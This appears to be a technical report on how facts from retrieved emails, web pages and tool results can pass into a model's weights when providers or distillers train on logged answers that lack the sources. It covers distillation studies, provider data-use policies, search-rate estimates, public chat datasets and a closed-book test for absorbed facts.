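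The students' first moves suggest that they had learned the average correction. With its memory, the teacher's first target along one axis averaged about 7 centimetres from the arm's starting position, compared with 11 centimetres without it. All four students aimed about 7 to 8 centimetres away. With the memory attached, first moves varied much more between episodes and followed the cube's position. This fits the earlier result that a student without the context can learn only an average over contexts, though Tu treats the explanation as exploratory. A student with more capacity or more data might have learned to adjust from what it could see.

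Booking references are similar, because the right answer depends on who is asking. If the question names the person, the code becomes an ordinary rare fact, which is hard to learn mainly because it probably appeared only once or twice.

### Procedures and advice

Retrieved advice can improve a student that never sees it. Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025), in *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, collected an agent's failed attempts at household tasks in a text game and at purchases in a simulated online shop. GPT-4o turned the failures into short hints, such as opening a container before putting something inside. The agent then retrieved three hints at the start of each new task. The researchers kept its successful runs (or high-scoring runs, for shopping), deleted the hints and fine-tuned the same model on the remaining text.

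| Qwen-2.5 model | Household, 14B | Household, 7B | Shopping, 14B | Shopping, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.9% | 26.5% | 60.9 | 28.1 |
| Original model with hints | 82.1% | 71.3% | 67.1 | 18.5 |
| Trained on good runs without hints | 85.5% | 62.7% | 72.1 | 54.4 |
| Trained on good runs with hints, then deleted | 91.0% | 73.9% | 72.4 | 61.0 |

The household figures are success rates, and the shopping figures are scores out of 100. Much of the improvement came from training on good runs of any kind, so the value of the hints is the difference between the last two rows. That difference ranges from almost nothing to 11 points, measured with a single training seed. On the shopping task, the smaller model did worse with hints in its input, but training on the best of its hinted runs worked better than training on its ordinary runs.

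Ibrahim and colleagues had no comparison in which the hints stayed in the training record. *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with written instructions and found an advantage for keeping them. An AI agent wrote the instructions, called "skills", which covered general practices such as checking a claim against independent evidence. A large teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, followed them in command-line, web-search and software tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on 512 of the resulting runs for each type of task, with the skills either kept in the input or removed. The loss covered only the teacher's output, which was identical in both versions. None of the students had the skills in their input at test time.

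Students that trained with the instructions scored higher in all six combinations of task and model size, by 2.15 to 4.01 points. Repeated evaluations of one model often differed by a few points, so no single comparison is conclusive, but the agreement across all six is stronger evidence.

Chen and colleagues' result is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found when they dropped written guidance from training records. The conflict may be due to the different teachers. Liu and colleagues trained each model on its own successful runs, while Chen and colleagues used runs by a much larger model, whose reasoning sometimes referred to the skills by name. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instructions help a student learn when an action applies, which it would otherwise have to work out from the behavior alone.

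Wu and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 points when fine-tuned on its own procedures, but lost 1.4 points when fine-tuned on procedures from a larger model in the same family and 7.5 points when they came from a model in another family. All of these procedures helped when the model read them as notes. A model distilled from a competitor's assistant may therefore learn that assistant's procedures less easily than a model trained on its own provider's logs learns the procedures in them.

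The AutoMaster result doesn't contradict the loss argument, because Chen and colleagues measured how well students solved problems, not whether they could recall the instructions. Keeping retrieved advice in a record may well produce a student that solves problems better but memorizes less of the advice.

### How close accidental transfer can come

Accidental transfer should usually fall short of the deliberate results, and 78% recall is unlikely for a typical looked-up fact. Researchers who want a model to learn a document write questions that cover it, repeat the material and choose training settings by checking how much the model has learned. A conversation log covers only what users happened to ask. Most answers draw on a few lines of a page, many questions appear once among unrelated material, and the developer chooses training settings for other purposes. Later training may then overwrite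 what the student learned.

Popular questions could be an exception. If thousands of people ask when an earthquake struck, the log contains the date in thousands of differently worded answers, much like the varied examples that worked best for O'Neill and colleagues. Repetition can help a lot even without variety. When Wu and colleagues copied each training item eight times, the gain from fine-tuning rose from 1.0 to 4.4 points for procedures and from 0.8 to 4.4 for state facts, nearly closing the gap with notes.

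However, repetition does not always help. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, many more passes through the same questions and answers raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42.4% to 46.8% on one document collection but lowered it from 75.1% to 72.2% on another. Users who ask the same thing in their own words would supply the variety those extra passes lacked.

A student could plausibly learn a popular fact from stripped logs about as well as from a deliberate effort to teach it. This does little harm if the fact is a past date, but if it is a ticket price or the name of a current office-holder, its popularity means the student is trained most on an answer that will go out of date.

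## What assistant providers log, train on and disclose

When someone connects Gmail to ChatGPT and asks for a booking reference, OpenAI promises not to train its general models on the email. But it may train on the reply, including the reference ChatGPT took from the email, unless the user has opted out. Google similarly trains on Gemini's replies. Anthropic and Mistral AI do not specify what happens to a reply that paraphrases a document excluded from training.

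These rules cover what each company may do with a conversation, but not how it turns conversations into training examples. They can therefore show that a company is free to create stripped records, but not that it does.

### OpenAI's exception for the reply

OpenAI states in its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* that it does not train its general models on data directly from connected Google apps "or derivations of that data". A summary of an email looks like a derivation, but OpenAI makes exceptions for conversations that users submit as feedback, for data they copy, paste or upload, and for data "included in ChatGPT's response".

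Suppose ChatGPT reads a dozen emails and replies that the booking reference is K7Q2XD. OpenAI may train on the question and the reply, but has to leave out the emails. This protects everything in the emails that the reply did not use, but it also removes the text from which the model being trained could have copied the code. In the planted-secret experiments, models memorized codes when that text was missing. The privacy rule could therefore make a model more likely to memorize the private detail left in the reply. OpenAI may already avoid this by discarding such conversations or removing the code from the reply.

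The general rule for other connected apps, such as Slack, is looser. According to *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may train on information accessed from apps if a user on a Free, Go, Plus or Pro plan has left "Improve the model for everyone" on. An intact record could then include a Slack message alongside the answer, which carries less risk if a loss mask covers the message.

OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* mentions further restrictions on some sources, which can exclude connected information or "particular tool responses". Removing one tool response and keeping the rest of the conversation turns an intact record into a stripped one. The document does not specify whether OpenAI also removes the answer that followed.

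Individual users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may still train on the entire conversation when a user gives feedback. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or its API by default.

### Two ways for Gemini to read the same inbox

Google's terms depend on which product processes the email. Google states in *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that it does not train its foundational models on personal emails, and that Gemini in Gmail keeps no data after completing a task such as summarizing a long message. If that data includes the summary, no record of the task is left to train on.

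The separate Gemini app can search the same inbox under different terms. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper about connecting Gemini to a user's own data, says that Gemini Apps do not train "directly" on a Gmail inbox or Google Photos library. Google does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used to help answer the prompts.

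This is the most specific disclosure from any of the four companies, but it doesn't establish what a student would learn. That depends on whether an excerpt containing the booking reference stays in the training record and whether a loss mask covers it.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google saves chats and uses them to train generative models when a setting called Keep Activity is on. When it is off, Google does not train on new chats unless the user sends feedback. But as of August 2026, Gemini cannot connect to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, with the setting off. People who want the Gemini app to search their mail therefore have to allow training on all their chats except those they mark as temporary. ChatGPT users can turn off training and keep their apps connected.

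Google also separates sources from conversations in other products. It does not train directly on files that users add to a Gemini notebook, but it uses their chats about those files to improve Gemini. In Chrome, Gemini collects the content of the page a user is viewing. Google logs that content only temporarily. Saved activity includes other information from the visit, but not the page content. If Google builds training examples from saved activity, they may therefore lack the page content.

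Rated conversations are an obvious choice for training, and feedback may produce a fuller record. When a user with Keep Activity off rates a reply, Google collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats, including any uploads and connected-app data in them. Anthropic excludes raw connector content from feedback.

A Gemini conversation about an email stays in the user's saved activity even if the user later deletes the email or disconnects Gmail. By default, Google deletes that activity after 18 months, though users can delete it sooner or change the period. If human reviewers have seen the conversation, Google keeps their copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

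### What Anthropic and Mistral leave open

Anthropic trains on chats from its consumer plans mainly when users have chosen to allow it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the data includes "the entire related conversation" but not raw content from connectors such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it directly into the conversation. Claude's replies are part of the conversation, and a paraphrase is not raw content, so these terms seem to allow training on Claude's paraphrase of a file. Anthropic does not address paraphrases or specify whether a sentence that Claude quotes from a file counts as copied.

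The same text can also fall under different rules depending on how Claude reached it. Anthropic includes data collected by its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, so a page Claude read in the browser could stay in the record, while the same page saved as a file in Google Drive would not.

Mistral AI promises in *Do you use my Connectors data for training?* never to train on data accessed through connectors, whatever the user's plan. It may train on conversations from Free, Pro and Student plans unless the user opts out. However, its description of conversation data mentions only the prompts, questions and other text that users enter. A reply based on an email retrieved through a connector could count as either conversation data or connector data. Mistral's promise is the strictest of the four only if the company treats such replies as connector data.

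| Personal account | Can the company train on the retrieved text? | Can it train on the reply? | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Google apps | No, with exceptions | Yes, including Google data in it | Opt-out |
| ChatGPT with other apps | Yes, unless the source is restricted | Yes | Opt-out |
| Gemini app with Gmail | Not the inbox directly, but excerpts and summaries | Yes | Opt-out, which also disconnects Gmail |
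| Gemini in Gmail | No | Google reports keeping no data | None needed |
| Claude with connectors | Not raw content | Probably, but not stated | Opt-in |
| Le Chat with connectors | No | Not stated | Opt-out |

Business customers have stronger protection. Mistral does not train on Team or Enterprise conversations, and OpenAI excludes business data from training by default. Google and Anthropic publish separate terms for work accounts. The risk that retrieved content will accidentally enter model weights through logged conversations therefore applies mainly to people who use personal accounts, including for work.

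### Chats imported from another assistant

Gemini users can import chats and memories from another AI assistant. Google saves this material with the user's other activity and uses it in the same ways, including to train generative models. Google may therefore train on answers that a competitor's model wrote.

Answers imported from another assistant may well arrive without their sources. Suppose Claude looked up the Harbour Museum's hours and answered 8 p.m. If the exported file holds only what appeared on the screen, Google receives the question and the answer but not the page Claude read. Google can't recover the page from its own logs because it never ran the search. An imported memory may hold even less, such as a note that the user flies to Tromsø on 14 May, without the user's question or the email the date came from.

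Importing a chat also changes which company's rules apply to it. Someone who turned off training in ChatGPT and then imported their chats into Gemini would need to check Google's setting as well. A detail that ChatGPT found in a Gmail message could return to Google in an imported chat, although Google does not train directly on the inbox it came from. Google does not disclose in its notice how many chats users import or how it selects them for training.

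### Publishers who allow search but refuse training

Website owners face a similar gap. OpenAI uses one crawler for search and another, GPTBot, to collect training data. A site can allow the first and refuse the second, so a newspaper can appear in ChatGPT's search results without offering its articles for training.

But the settings apply to pages that OpenAI crawls. If ChatGPT reads a newspaper article and restates its findings, the reply is part of a user's conversation. The user's training setting, which the newspaper can't control, appears to determine whether OpenAI can train on that reply.

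OpenAI's browser, Atlas, had separate training controls for pages and chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company trained on the pages people browsed only if they turned on an extra setting, and it excluded pages that blocked GPTBot. Users who allowed training on their chats also allowed training on any website content they had attached to those chats. These rules no longer apply because OpenAI has retired Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*).

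### What the companies do about personal data

The companies try to remove or disguise personal data. According to OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025), the company separates conversations from user accounts, removes duplicate content, and masks personal information with a tool called Privacy Filter. It also trains its models to refuse requests for private information and to avoid repeating training data.

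In April 2026, OpenAI released a version of Privacy Filter that anyone can download and run. It can detect names, addresses, account numbers and private dates (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter*, 2026).

Masking addresses the problem most directly. If the filter replaces K7Q2XD with a placeholder in the reply, the student has no code to learn, whether or not the record includes the email. But the filter has to recognize the code first, and six letters and digits could also be a product number. The filter targets personal information, so it might leave in an unannounced product's launch date or the price in a confidential offer, and it isn't designed to remove the museum's closing time.

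The other steps help less. Separating a chat from its account does not remove the name from a reply that begins "Marta, your flight to Tromsø". Removing duplicates should reduce memorization, since repetition had a large effect on it in the planted-secret experiments. But if a thousand people ask for the same closing time in their own words, their chats are not duplicates, so this step would not remove them.

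A detail can remain in an assistant's reply even when the provider has made the data it came from less precise. Google stores a user's location only as a general area with at least 1,000 users, but it warns that a chat may still contain the location if Gemini mentioned it, for instance by naming the user's city in a list of restaurants.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the company's models do not store or retain copies of their training data. This is true in the sense that the weights contain no file with the email in it. But in an OpenAI study by Schwarzschild and colleagues, models reproduced planted codes exactly from memory. The owner of a booking reference is affected in much the same way whether the model stored the code as a copy or as a pattern in its weights.

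OpenAI also uses a growing amount of synthetic data, which it presents as a possible way to protect privacy. Synthetic examples about invented people would protect privacy, but answers that a model writes using a search tool or a user's documents can contain real facts, just as logged conversations can.

### How often ChatGPT searches

This matters only for answers that use retrieved text, and estimates of how common those are vary widely. The marketing-data company Semrush studied more than a billion lines of US *clickstream* data, which records what people do online, from October 2024 to February 2026. Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*, published by an outlet Semrush owns, reports that ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries at the end of that period, down from 46% in late 2024. MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries* reports from the same study that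 the share of sessions with search enabled varied between 15% and 66.3% over time.

Part of the decline may come from a change in the sample. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT growing as a traffic referrer, reshaping search behavior* reports the same 46% from an earlier Semrush analysis of global data. If the later study took its starting figure from that analysis, it compared users worldwide with users in the United States.

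Similarweb, another seller of web-traffic data, reports far lower numbers. Its *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts the share of US ChatGPT prompts with citations at about 6.8% in May 2026, up from 1.6% in June 2025. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions* gives 1.3% for June 2025 and reports that Similarweb counts answers with at least one external link, on desktop only. Both data sellers extrapolate from samples of users.

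| What the company counted | Sample | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush: sessions with search enabled | US, desktop and mobile | October 2024 to February 2026 | 15% to 66.3% |
| Semrush: queries that used search | US, desktop and mobile | February 2026 | 34.5% |
| Similarweb: answers with an external link | US, desktop | February 2026 | About 4.5% |
| Similarweb: answers with an external link | US, desktop | May 2026 | 6.8% |
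| Graphite: answers with signs of a search | Prompts comparing products or companies | July and August 2026 | 58% |

In February 2026, Semrush's figure was more than seven times Similarweb's. The main reason is probably that the two companies counted different things. ChatGPT can read search results and answer without linking to any of them. Some of Semrush's "search-enabled" queries may also never have led to a search, since the earlier analysis distinguished between queries with search turned on and off.

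The measured search rate also depends on the choice of prompts. For *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking*, the marketing firm Graphite sent ChatGPT 100 questions comparing products, brands or companies, 100 times each, and found signs of a search in 58% of the answers. People ask ChatGPT for many things that need no search, such as rewriting an email, so this figure overstates how often it searches in ordinary use. The same question could also lead to a search on one attempt and not on another. For example, a question about the best texting service for businesses led to a search 31% of the time.

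Graphite also found that some commercial tracking tools appear to force ChatGPT to search, which puts citations in nearly every answer they collect. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has sometimes shown links without any visible sign of a search, so counting links can overstate retrieval as well as understate it. In data from seoClarity, a vendor of search-marketing tools, the share of US answers with a citation fell from 72% to 52% in March 2026, which was still roughly ten times Similarweb's level that spring. The prompts behind the two figures probably differ a great deal.

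Semrush's query figure is the most useful one here, because a page the model read matters even if the model didn't link to it. A reasonable rough guess is that assistants searched the web for a third of queries in early 2026. These studies do not measure how often assistants read emails, files or database entries.

Similarweb found links in 22.6% of travel answers, 13.5% of retail answers and 10.7% of sports answers, but only 4.8% of education answers. If searches follow the same pattern, retrieved text is most common in topics where the facts are mainly prices, schedules and results.

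### An illustrative estimate

The share of all answers that pass a retrieved fact into a later model's weights is a product of five smaller shares:

$$f = s_{\text{retrieved}} \times s_{\text{trained}} \times s_{\text{stripped}} \times s_{\text{unknown}} \times s_{\text{learned}}$$

Each share is a fraction of the answers that remain after the previous share is applied. This matters most for s_unknown, the fraction whose retrieved fact is not already in the student's weights. In ordinary answers written by volunteers, about four fifths of the factual claims were already in a small open model's weights. Search answers probably contain more facts that the student lacks, but the student may be newer than the teacher and may have learned some of them from its own web data.

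Public information covers only parts of this product. The numbers below are illustrative. The first row uses the range of published search and citation figures, and the other rows are guesses chosen to show how much the result depends on them.

| Share | What is public | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that use retrieved text | Outside estimates for ChatGPT | 7% | 30% | 58% |
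| Those used for training | Rules, but no numbers | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Those stripped of the retrieved text | Rules, but no numbers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Those whose retrieved fact is new to the student | Measured only for answers written by volunteers | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Those whose fact recurs enough for the student to learn it | Laboratory thresholds only | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Illustrative result per billion answers** | Nothing | **About 1** | **7,500** | **4.7 million** |

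The high result is more than three million times the low one. The disagreement over how often ChatGPT searches accounts for a factor of only about eight, and the other four shares account for a factor of about 400,000. Providers could count two of those four from their own records: the share they train on and the share they strip.

The middle result also overstates the number of different facts. If a student needs 16 appearances to learn a fact, as it did for the bank-reference codes, 7,500 answers would contain at most about 470 different facts.

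The shares also affect one another. A provider that trains on ten times as many conversations will see each fact about ten times as often, so more facts will recur enough for the student to learn them. It can therefore be more useful to follow a single fact. If users look it up n times, the expected number of stripped records that contain it is

$$m = n \times s_{\text{trained}} \times s_{\text{stripped}}$$

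With the middle values of 1% and 50%, a fact needs about 3,200 lookups to appear in 16 stripped records. People could easily look up a popular museum's closing time that often. A booking reference that its owner looks up three times has an expected count of 0.015, or about a 1.5% chance of appearing at all. But if a million people each looked up their own reference three times, about 15,000 stripped records would contain one. Nearly all of those codes would appear only once. In the planted-secret experiments, models could not reproduce codes they had seen once but ranked them well above chance.

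## Distilled outputs and public chat datasets that lack the retrieved text

A company that trains on answers from somebody else's assistant doesn't have the assistant's logs. It has only what a search API returns or chats that users have made public, and these don't normally include the pages the assistant read. Public chats often don't even record whether the assistant searched, so a developer can't easily tell whether an answer came from retrieved text that is missing from the record or from the assistant's memory.

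### What a search API returns

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that can search the web before they answer. Microsoft offers OpenAI's search tool on its cloud service, with Bing supplying the results. The table shows what the three main APIs return besides the answer, according to their documentation.

| API | Readable page text | Links | Other traces of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
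| OpenAI, Responses | None described | Cited pages, plus every address consulted if the customer asks | Usually the search queries |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | None described | Cited pages only | None described |
| Anthropic | Up to 150 characters per citation | Address, title and last update of each result | Search queries and encrypted page content |
| Google | None in the sample response | Addresses and titles of sources | Search queries, and a map from sentences to sources |

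The search model in OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, always retrieves information before it answers. Every record in a training file built from its output therefore lacks the retrieved text, unless the developer fetches the pages separately. The newer Responses interface can list every address the model consulted, often more than it cites, but only if the developer requests the list. Some entries are live feeds of sports, weather or financial data. A buyer who checks such a feed a week later will probably not find the share price that the model read.

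Anthropic's API encrypts the page content in search results so that only Claude can use it. When a customer sends that content back in the next message, the API decrypts it and restores the results to Claude's context. If a student model outside Anthropic were trained on the stored conversation, its training data would contain a meaningless string in place of the page.

The short readable quotations help, but they can omit part of the answer. In Anthropic's sample response, Claude gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's date of birth and adds that he was born in Petoskey, Michigan. The quotation attached to that sentence contains the date but ends before mentioning a town. A student model with the quotation in its input could copy the date but would have to produce "Petoskey" from its weights.

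Developers may also save only part of the response they receive. The basic code samples from OpenAI and Google print only the text of the answer. OpenAI's text includes inline citations by default, but Google keeps the sources in separate metadata, so the text of its sample weather forecast for Chicago has no sign of a search. The sample's input count also appears to leave out the search results, since it is only 10 tokens, about the length of a short question, whereas Anthropic's count includes them.

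In the Shannon example, Claude announces a search and then begins its answer with "Based on the search results". If the developer drops the search results, training on text like this, or on OpenAI's text with links, could teach a student model to cite sources it has not read.

### Contracts that forbid training or storage

An April 2024 version of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* prohibited customers from training on "Grounded Results". The 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* uses that term for the responses Google generates from a user's prompt. If the earlier document used it in the same way, the ban covered the answers as well as the links. A May 2024 version of the Gemini API terms prohibited customers from using the service to develop competing models, whether or not the answers involved a search.

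The April 2024 terms also let customers store the text of some answers they had displayed, but not the web addresses. A customer who followed the terms could not have trained on the resulting archive, but if it had reached a training set some other way, nobody could have used it to find the original pages. Google may have changed these terms since.

### Missing sources in ShareChat

A developer can also collect answers without paying for an API. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five assistants had made public with the share button. They found the links through the Internet Archive, opened each page in an automated browser and saved the conversation and some of the features around it.

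| Assistant | Conversations | Does the dataset keep source links? | Conversations with at least one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | No | Unknown |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | Yes | 8,545 (49.4%) |
| Grok | 14,415 | Yes | 8,242 (57.2%) |
| Gemini | 7,402 | No | Unknown |
| Claude | 946 | No | Unknown |

Conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude make up 78% of the dataset, which has no source field for them. Only about 12% of all the conversations have a recorded source, and for those the dataset stores the link but not the linked page.

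A conversation in the other 88% may lack a source because the assistant never retrieved any text, for example when it rewrote an email or explained a theorem from memory. In that case, the record is complete. But the assistant may also have searched without showing a link, or shown a link that the collection software did not save. Anonymization could also have removed the link, since Yan and colleagues list web addresses among the personal details their filter removes.

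Perplexity was built around web search and, according to Yan and colleagues, consistently shows its sources, yet about half of its conversations in ShareChat have none. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) reports citation-like wording in 10.3% of Perplexity's answers in a language-filtered version of the dataset. Of those answers, 39.8% had no surviving link or source, so at least some of the missing sources seem to have been lost in collection or release. Biswas and Lin also warn that the absence of a source field for ChatGPT and Gemini does not show whether those products displayed citations.

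It is nearly impossible to know how many of ShareChat's ChatGPT records are missing retrieved text. Web-traffic companies' estimates of how often ChatGPT searched or linked to a page in late 2024 and mid-2025 range from 1.3% to 46%. At those rates, about 1,300 to 47,000 of ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations would have used retrieved text. This range is rough because the estimates count single queries or answers rather than whole conversations, and people don't share a random sample of their chats.

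An answer's wording is a poor guide to whether the assistant searched. Biswas and Lin's software analyzed 368,644 English exchanges from ShareChat and a second collection, WildChat, and found references to research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but written web addresses in only 1.33%. In a small manual check, about a third of the detected references were false alarms, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. Models that had looked nothing up may have written many of the rest, since a model can write "studies suggest" from memory. Training on these answers would expose a student model to many appeals to authority with nothing in the record to support them, whether or not the assistant had searched.

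### Search Arena and WildChat

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this uncertainty because its models had search tools. Visitors to its website put questions to two unnamed models and could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks, the project collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. The released data includes the URLs of retrieved pages and the models' reasoning traces, which are the working notes a model writes before its answer.

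The dataset apparently does not include the text of the cited pages. To check whether those pages supported the answers, the researchers had to download them. They collected more than 20,000 documents for 780 conversations and left out samples whose pages they could not retrieve. At the same rate, restoring the text for the whole collection would require about 600,000 downloads, and many of the pages will have changed since spring 2025.

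Reasoning traces may preserve some of the missing text, because models often discuss what they have read before they answer. But a trace helps only if the student receives it as input. If the trace counts in the loss, the student also has to predict the first mention of the closing time, which it cannot copy from anything earlier in the record.

Even a page that is still online may not contain the fact. Miroyan and colleagues sorted citations by whether the page supported the claim, then estimated how each kind was associated with winning a vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seemed to like both about equally. This correlation, from a sample of about 800 conversations, doesn't prove that the citations won the votes. Still, a developer who trained only on winning answers might favor ones with many citations, including irrelevant ones.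 Restoring an irrelevant page to the record would still give the student model nothing relevant to copy.

The votes also give some indication of how often these questions require information that a model lacks. When the researchers entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without search, voters preferred its search-enabled opponent 126 times and the version without search 90 times, with 99 ties. The gap was clearest on factual lookups. Votes measure preference rather than knowledge, but the pattern is consistent with search answers containing more facts missing from the weights than ordinary answers do.

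WildChat is much larger, with about 3.2 million conversations. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT through their own website in exchange for permission to publish the logs. Yan and colleagues point out that this kind of collection gives users a plain interface without the commercial product's tools, so many WildChat answers may involve no search. Biswas and Lin found web addresses in 2.5% of the answers they studied, but a model can write an address from memory, so these links don't prove that it opened a page.

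The three collections therefore pose different risks as training data:

| Collection | Did the assistant search? | What survives of the source |
|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | Sometimes, and usually impossible to tell | Links for some Perplexity and Grok conversations |
| Search Arena | Usually | Addresses and reasoning traces, apparently without page text |
| WildChat | Probably seldom | Any links written in the answer |

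Search Arena is the smallest of the three but probably has the highest share of answers that would become stripped records if someone kept only the questions and answers. Its licence allows commercial reuse with attribution, while ShareChat's allows only non-commercial research, and ShareChat users must also follow each assistant's own terms. Search Arena's creators suggest using the conversations to train models that predict human preferences, and Yan and colleagues likewise suggest that their data could supply signals for training.

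### Search agents trained on whole traces

Developers who want a student to search need to show it what searching looks like, so they usually keep the tool results. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, a study from the Chinese retailer JD.com, describe a typical arrangement. A teacher answers a question with search tools, and the training record is

$$\tau = [(r_1, a_1, o_1), \dots, (r_m, a_m, o_m), \hat{y}]$$

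where r is the teacher's reasoning at each step, a is its search or other tool action, o is what the tool returned, and ŷ is the final answer. These are intact records, and a loss mask can exclude the observations.

The teacher may already have the answer in its weights, though, in which case its searches are partly unnecessary. Liu, Liang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their software built multi-step questions by starting from an entity, such as a person or place, and following links between web pages. They asked each of three teachers whether it was familiar with the starting entity, then had it answer 300 questions without tools.

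| Teacher | Correct without tools, familiar entity | Correct without tools, unfamiliar entity |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44.1% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.3% | 27.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 84.2% | 57.0% |

These questions were meant to require deep searching, yet Kimi-K3 answered more than half of them from memory even when it had labeled the entity unfamiliar. A search in the record is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the search. Accidental internalization depends on whether the *student's* weights already contain the fact, and a smaller student may lack much of what a teacher like Kimi-K3 has in its weights. Training on the teacher's answers could transfer facts from the teacher's weights as well as from the pages it retrieved, and the record would not show which source a fact came from.

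To make each teacher model actually search, Liu, Liang and colleagues rebuilt the questions using only entities it reported not knowing. The teachers then made 2.9% to 39.0% more tool calls. Students trained on the new traces scored 6.2 to 8.5 percentage points higher than students trained on the same number of ordinary traces. In the largest run, training on 7,611 traces from Kimi-K3 raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 44.1% to 66.4% on part of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. These gains reflect better searching, so they do not measure how many facts the student memorized during training.

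Any two of the three teachers agreed on whether an entity was familiar for 84% to 90% of a shared pool of 5,995 entities. If a student's knowledge overlaps with theirs to a similar degree, most of what a teacher has to look up will be new to the student too.

The same filter could do harm if a developer later reduced the traces to questions and final answers. Choosing unfamiliar entities improves an intact trace because it gives the teacher something to look for. In the reduced traces, that choice would fill the training set with facts the student doesn't know, the kind of data that made models less accurate in the fine-tuning experiments on unknown facts. Nobody appears to have compared training on the intact and reduced versions of the same traces.

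At least one published training recipe, the biography pilot in *FLAME*, keeps only the question and the answer. The student model became slightly less accurate, which is a reason for caution about this method. A developer could accidentally do the same thing by saving only the answer text from one of the search APIs.

### When the teacher already has the fact

Even when the tool results are kept, the teacher that scores the student's searches in on-policy distillation often has extra information, such as the correct answer or the passages that support it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, tested whether this makes the teacher undervalue searches that the student needs.

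Researchers took 698 searches that a model had made while answering HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. A frozen 3-billion-parameter teacher model scored each search by the probability it assigned to the query's words, once with a relevant fact added to its input and once without. The researchers counted a search as useful if the student's final answer was better with the supporting passages visible than with them masked. The teacher gave 251 of the 396 useful searches (63.4%) a lower score when it had the fact.

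In the museum example, a teacher that has already been told "8 p.m." would often give a lower score to looking up the opening hours, even though the student does not have the fact and still needs the search. On-policy training does little to teach a fact that the student would almost never write, so the student might learn to skip the search without learning the answer. Sun and colleagues measured the teacher's scores but not this outcome, which remains a prediction.

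Their remedy is to estimate whether the student can already recall the fact. Before each step, the student answers a short question about the fact 32 times without searching, and the researchers convert its confidence into a number k between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a term that selects the relevant words, the feedback on the student's next action is

$$c = k\,z_{\text{use}} + (1-k)\,z_{\text{seek}}$$

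z_use and z_seek are scores between −1 and 1. The first comes from a teacher that has the fact and should use it, and the second from a teacher told to look for evidence. k is near 1 when the student can reliably recall the museum's hours, so training favors stating them, and near 0 when it can't, so training favors the search.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven question sets, compared with 47.2% for a similar method that did not adjust for what the student could recall. The model made 7.2% fewer searches on simple questions and 2.9% more on questions requiring several steps. The accuracy gain is small, but the number of searches changed as intended. The method depends on knowing which fact each search was for. The experiments used reference answers and supporting passages to determine this, but someone training on purchased answers or a public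 chat dataset usually has neither.

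## Testing for absorbed knowledge and preventing it

One way to test whether a student has absorbed retrieved facts is to turn off its search tool and ask for them. A correct answer isn't proof, because the student may have guessed or learned the fact from ordinary web text. A useful test needs a comparison that distinguishes absorption from these explanations.

### A closed-book test before and after training

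Suppose a developer is about to fine-tune a model on stripped records from a large log. The developer samples 2,000 facts that the assistant took from retrieved text, such as the Harbour Museum's closing time, randomly assigns half to a control group, and removes every record that states a control fact. Facts from the same page should go into the same group, because one answer often states several of them. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that applies a similar rule by keeping questions that rely on the same passage together when it splits data into training and validation sets.

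The model then answers questions about all 2,000 facts before training and again afterwards, with no search and no supporting text. The effect of the records is

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{trained facts}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control facts}}$$

If accuracy rises from 10% to 25% on the trained facts and from 10% to 13% on the control facts, the records account for 12 of the 15 points gained on the trained facts. The control facts are needed because a student can also get better at guessing. Each fact needs questions in several forms, since a student may recall it in one form but not in another.

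A positive result proves that the student learned facts from these records. It doesn't prove that the missing pages were the reason, because the student might have learned just as much from records that included the pages.

A negative result only sets an upper limit on how many facts the student absorbed. If the student can recall none of 1,000 randomly chosen facts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which would be 3,000 facts in a log with a million different ones. A random sample will also consist mostly of facts that one person looked up once, so the developer should sample popular facts separately.

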